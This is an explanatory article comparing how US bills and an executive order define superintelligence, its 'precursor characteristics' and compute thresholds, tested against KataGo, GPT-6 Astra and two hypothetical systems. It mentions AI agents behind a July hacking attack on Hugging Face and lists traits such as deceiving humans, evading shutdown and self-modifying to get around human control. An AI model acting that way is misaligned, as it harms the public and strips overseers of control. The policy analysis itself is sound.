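Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a more detailed definition in September 2025. The text of this bill, S. 2938, is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. An AI counts as superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics, or "can easily be modified" to have them:

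- it can make a device or program work effectively on its own for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad goals;
- it can make a device or program match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it can potentially give a device or program the capacity to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

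The bill wouldn't ban a system that met this definition. It would make developers of very large models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge how close AI was to superintelligence and draw up options for dealing with it, including nationalisation.

S. 2938 is much less strict about what counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill lists seven kinds, any one of which is enough, and the first is an AI that behaves contrary to its instructions. The July attack on Hugging Face would count. Read literally, the definition also covers a chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator asked for 100. This breadth would be a serious flaw in a criminal law, but in this bill the phrase mostly determines what the programme tests for.

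The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose criminal penalties. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Under the act, a system is a superintelligence if it meets either a test of broad ability or a test of power. The sponsors have described these tests in several ways, so the table compares their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with two press releases, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and the one in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

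| Description | Test of broad ability | Test of power |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments |
| Press release, 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

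The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban. Under the early summary, an AGI that only matched humans would have counted as an illegal superintelligence. Axios reports that on the same day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The later wording would not cover a system that only equalled humans. "Most domains" is also stricter than "a broad range", since thirty varied domains out of a hundred might be a broad range but would not be a majority.

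President Trump uses the term far more broadly. Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026), published on 29 September, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence" (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). That meaning covers roughly any machine-based system that pursues goals humans have set by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A separate federal definition was due in late November, and a narrow one would exclude most of these systems.

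Trump had explained the change to the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* took his remarks to show that he didn't know "superintelligence" had an established meaning.

The order doesn't change bills that contain their own definition of the term, but it makes political statements harder to interpret. When Trump promised to "encourage" superintelligence, Casar objected that superintelligence could kill countless people. Trump may have meant AI in general. Still, they disagree about more than the word, because Trump has also dismissed calls to pause advanced AI.

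### Precursor characteristics

The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article against the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. Reason, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* between them mention the capacity to:

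- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- hack into computers without authorisation;
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions or improve itself recursively;
- evade commands to shut down.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for use inside a company. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so a law limited to public releases would not have covered it. S. 2938 has a similar gap because it counts a model as deployed only when someone gets access to it outside the developer's custody. The developer of an internal model would still have to take part in the bill's testing programme.

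Like the danger levels that AI companies use, the precursor list covers one kind of ability at a time. But OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking specifies well-defended targets, while a trait like "deceive humans" has no obvious minimum, and even a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs. A court would probably find that bluffing at poker couldn't lead to superintelligence, but it might never consider that question if a listed trait counts automatically.

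"Greatly accelerate" is also unclear. Reason cites a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for more than half of the added speed, progress was at least a third faster and at most twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which may or may not count as "greatly." Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier, so a company could break the law by automating research without speeding it up much.

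### The computing threshold

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the House version generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. S. 2938 sets its threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶.

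A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters and trains on fragments of text called tokens. Training a typical model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the threshold would cover some models from as early as 2023.

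Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. Read literally, this pause could stop a company from retraining a public model to repair a safety flaw, unless the law made an exception. The pause would let a chatbot that was already public stay in use, but the ban on precursors would make it illegal even to possess that chatbot if it could deceive people or help automate AI research.

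### Four systems as test cases

The table applies each definition to two real systems and two hypothetical ones. "The hacker" is better than any human at breaking into computers and weak at everything else. "The oracle" is better than everyone at nearly every cognitive task but can only answer questions.

| Definition | KataGo | GPT-6 Astra | The hacker | The oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
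| S. 2938 | No | Unclear | No | Depends why it can't act |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September summary | No | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September release | No | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar precursors | Almost certainly not | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the executive order includes **KataGo**, because choosing a move is a decision that influences a virtual environment. KataGo excels at one game rather than a broad range of domains, and it couldn't disempower anybody. It is hard to see how its improvement through playing against itself could lead to superintelligence, though someone might argue that this counts as modifying its own functions. The pause probably wouldn't cover it either. At a V100 processor's top speed of about 125 trillion operations a second, 15,000 days of training come to roughly 1.6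 × 10²³ operations, about a sixtieth of the pause's threshold.

**GPT-6 Astra** is harder to classify, mainly because neither bill's description specifies which humans a system has to match or exceed. Astra's results in mathematics don't show that it beats all humans at essentially everything, so it probably falls outside the Statement. It matches or exceeds a typical adult at writing, mathematics, programming and a good deal else, which is arguably a broad range, but it might not match specialists across that range. Whether it exceeds people across *most* domains also depends on how the domains are divided. Counting every branch of mathematics separately would raise the share of domains in which it does, while counting every manual skill would lower it. Nobody has shown that Astra could disempower humanity.

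S. 2938 raises further questions about Astra. OpenAI's agents worked on their own for days in July, but they made so many mistakes that whether they worked "effectively" could be disputed. The self-modification requirement is easy to meet because it includes both "potentially" and "could plausibly".

Astra very probably has a precursor characteristic, since OpenAI itself rates the model Critical for hacking. Safeguards that stop a model from displaying such a trait to the public would be a weak defense for a company that switched them off for its own tests, as OpenAI did in July, because the bill also covers internal use.

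**The hacker** best fits the argument that an AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent, but the definitions based on broad ability do not cover it. A system has to meet every requirement in S. 2938, and the hacker fails the one about most domains, so it would not count even if it shut down a thousand hospitals. It might also fall below both computing thresholds, since a specialised model may need far less training than a general one.

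The Sanders–Casar test of power is less clear about the hacker. A system that could only hack would lack most of the abilities needed to disempower humanity. But the early summary also mentioned "undermining" the US government, which a brilliant hacker might well manage. A lawyer could argue either that undermining one government falls short of disempowering humanity or that the summary counts it as an example. The September release mentions only "overthrowing" the government, which is harder. The precursor list is the only provision in either bill that would clearly ban the hacker, and Reason attacks that list for covering too much.

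**The oracle**, by contrast, meets every test of broad ability except possibly the one in S. 2938, which also requires a system to work on its own. If the oracle can't act only because nobody has connected it to the internet or given it suitable software, someone could "easily" modify it, so it would meet the bill's definition. If it can't act because it loses track of any plan after a few minutes, it might not. But a better harness can fix some weaknesses, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart in advance.

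The oracle might not meet the test of power. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes that test as the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and the oracle can only plan. Like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, it could still give advice that led people to carry out the plan. The bill would ban the oracle anyway because of its broad ability. The oracle also has at least two precursor characteristics, since good answers are enough to accelerate AI research or help someone design a weapon.

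### Would the ban cover human-level AI?

Gary Marcus, who wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, opposed the bill the day it was announced. He argued in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was "too broad" and would leave the United States behind. He was responding to the early version, and his post reproduced a message warning that the bill would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance.

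The change to "exceeds" answers part of that criticism, but the precursor list brings most of the problem back. A model could help automate research or deceive people while being worse than an average adult at most things. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. It quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI.

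Sanders and Casar might not regard this as an objection. They present the hacking and the automated research as reasons for the bill, and Casar says it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence. He told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he sounded hopeful about medical breakthroughs. Both are consistent with banning today's leading models, as long as smaller and more specialised ones remain legal. So Reason seems to be right about what the bill covers, and the dispute is whether the leading models should be legal.

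A ban also doesn't have to be permanent. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's proposal would let developers keep working on narrow tools and on systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control those systems. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet instead of a ban that only Congress could lift.

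Aguirre's wording does not require a definition of superintelligence, but it seems to allow a program that can only break into computers. Such a program is a narrow tool, and the wording permits narrow tools even if they are above the frontier in hacking. It would be easy to fix this by requiring approval for any system, however narrow, that passes the frontier in a dangerous domain.

### Can anyone test for the power to disempower humanity?

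The test of power is closer to what people fear than the test of broad ability is, and it resembles Carlsmith's definition, which includes only skills that bring real-world power. But a laboratory cannot let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could, and even a test of hacking went badly wrong in July.

Whether a model counts as a superintelligence also depends on the rest of the world's defences, so an unchanged model could stop being one when those defences improved. This is sensible as an account of danger but difficult for a developer to apply, because developers can't measure every government's defences. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial risk, so researchers who trained a powerful model without being sure it was legal could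 be criminally liable. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that prison sentences of up to 20 years would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people acting independently of a company. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01.

The precursor list is partly meant to avoid this difficulty. A tester can check whether a model obeys a shutdown command, or finds flaws in a copy of some software, without testing whether it could overthrow a government. The new department would also monitor leading systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These measures would make the law more practical, but only if the individual tests predict what a system could do with all its abilities together. The July attack, in which agents pooled what they learned, is a reason to doubt that the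 tests can do this.

Marcus calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and worries that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He doesn't explain how, but a government could, for example, interpret "deceive humans" strictly for a company it disliked and leniently for companies it favored. More exact definitions would make that harder.

Marcus also complains that the bill concentrates on hypothetical risks and neglects present ones. Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel". That is a fair reason to act before a disaster, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems the law should cover.

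### Is computing power a good proxy?

Training computation is a poor measure of danger. A large model for predicting the weather could exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and be harmless, while an AI that hacks computers might be far below it. The threshold also doesn't account for how long a model reasons when people use it, what software surrounds it or how many copies are running.

A fixed compute threshold would also allow increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in a little over two years by one that takes 10²⁵. They also list a tenfold estimate, which would shorten this to one year.

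Both bills have provisions for this. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If efficiency triples annually, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds each year to keep covering models of the same ability. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would provide strategies that account for better algorithms, but changing the threshold would require a joint resolution of Congress. That requirement protects developers from an overzealous official but makes the threshold much more likely to be out of date.

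The best argument for using computing power as the threshold is that developers can estimate it before training begins. Nobody can test a model's hacking skills until the model exists, and by then a ban on developing it has already failed. A computing threshold therefore makes more sense for deciding which projects need supervision than for defining superintelligence, and both bills use it roughly that way. Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a cruder restriction that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium needs no definition of superintelligence, but it would also hold back plenty of AI that nobody considers dangerous.

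A numerical threshold would also be useful in an international agreement, because governments that distrust each other would probably find it easier to count chips than to agree on whether a secret model could overthrow one of them. Marcus objects to a ban that applies only to the United States, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without a treaty. The bill would direct the US government to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

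### Where the bills stand

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also received S. 2938, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Sanders–Casar bills were still in committee in November. None of the three had become law, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

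A ban became more likely when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said the next day that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda from day one. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even people who worry about superintelligence don't all fully support a ban. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors while calling for "a more measured approach".

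Casar now talks about starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he said it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill could avoid the word "superintelligence", but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the current bill, according to Reason, uses once and never defines. It would also have to specify how much of AI research people must keep doing themselves.
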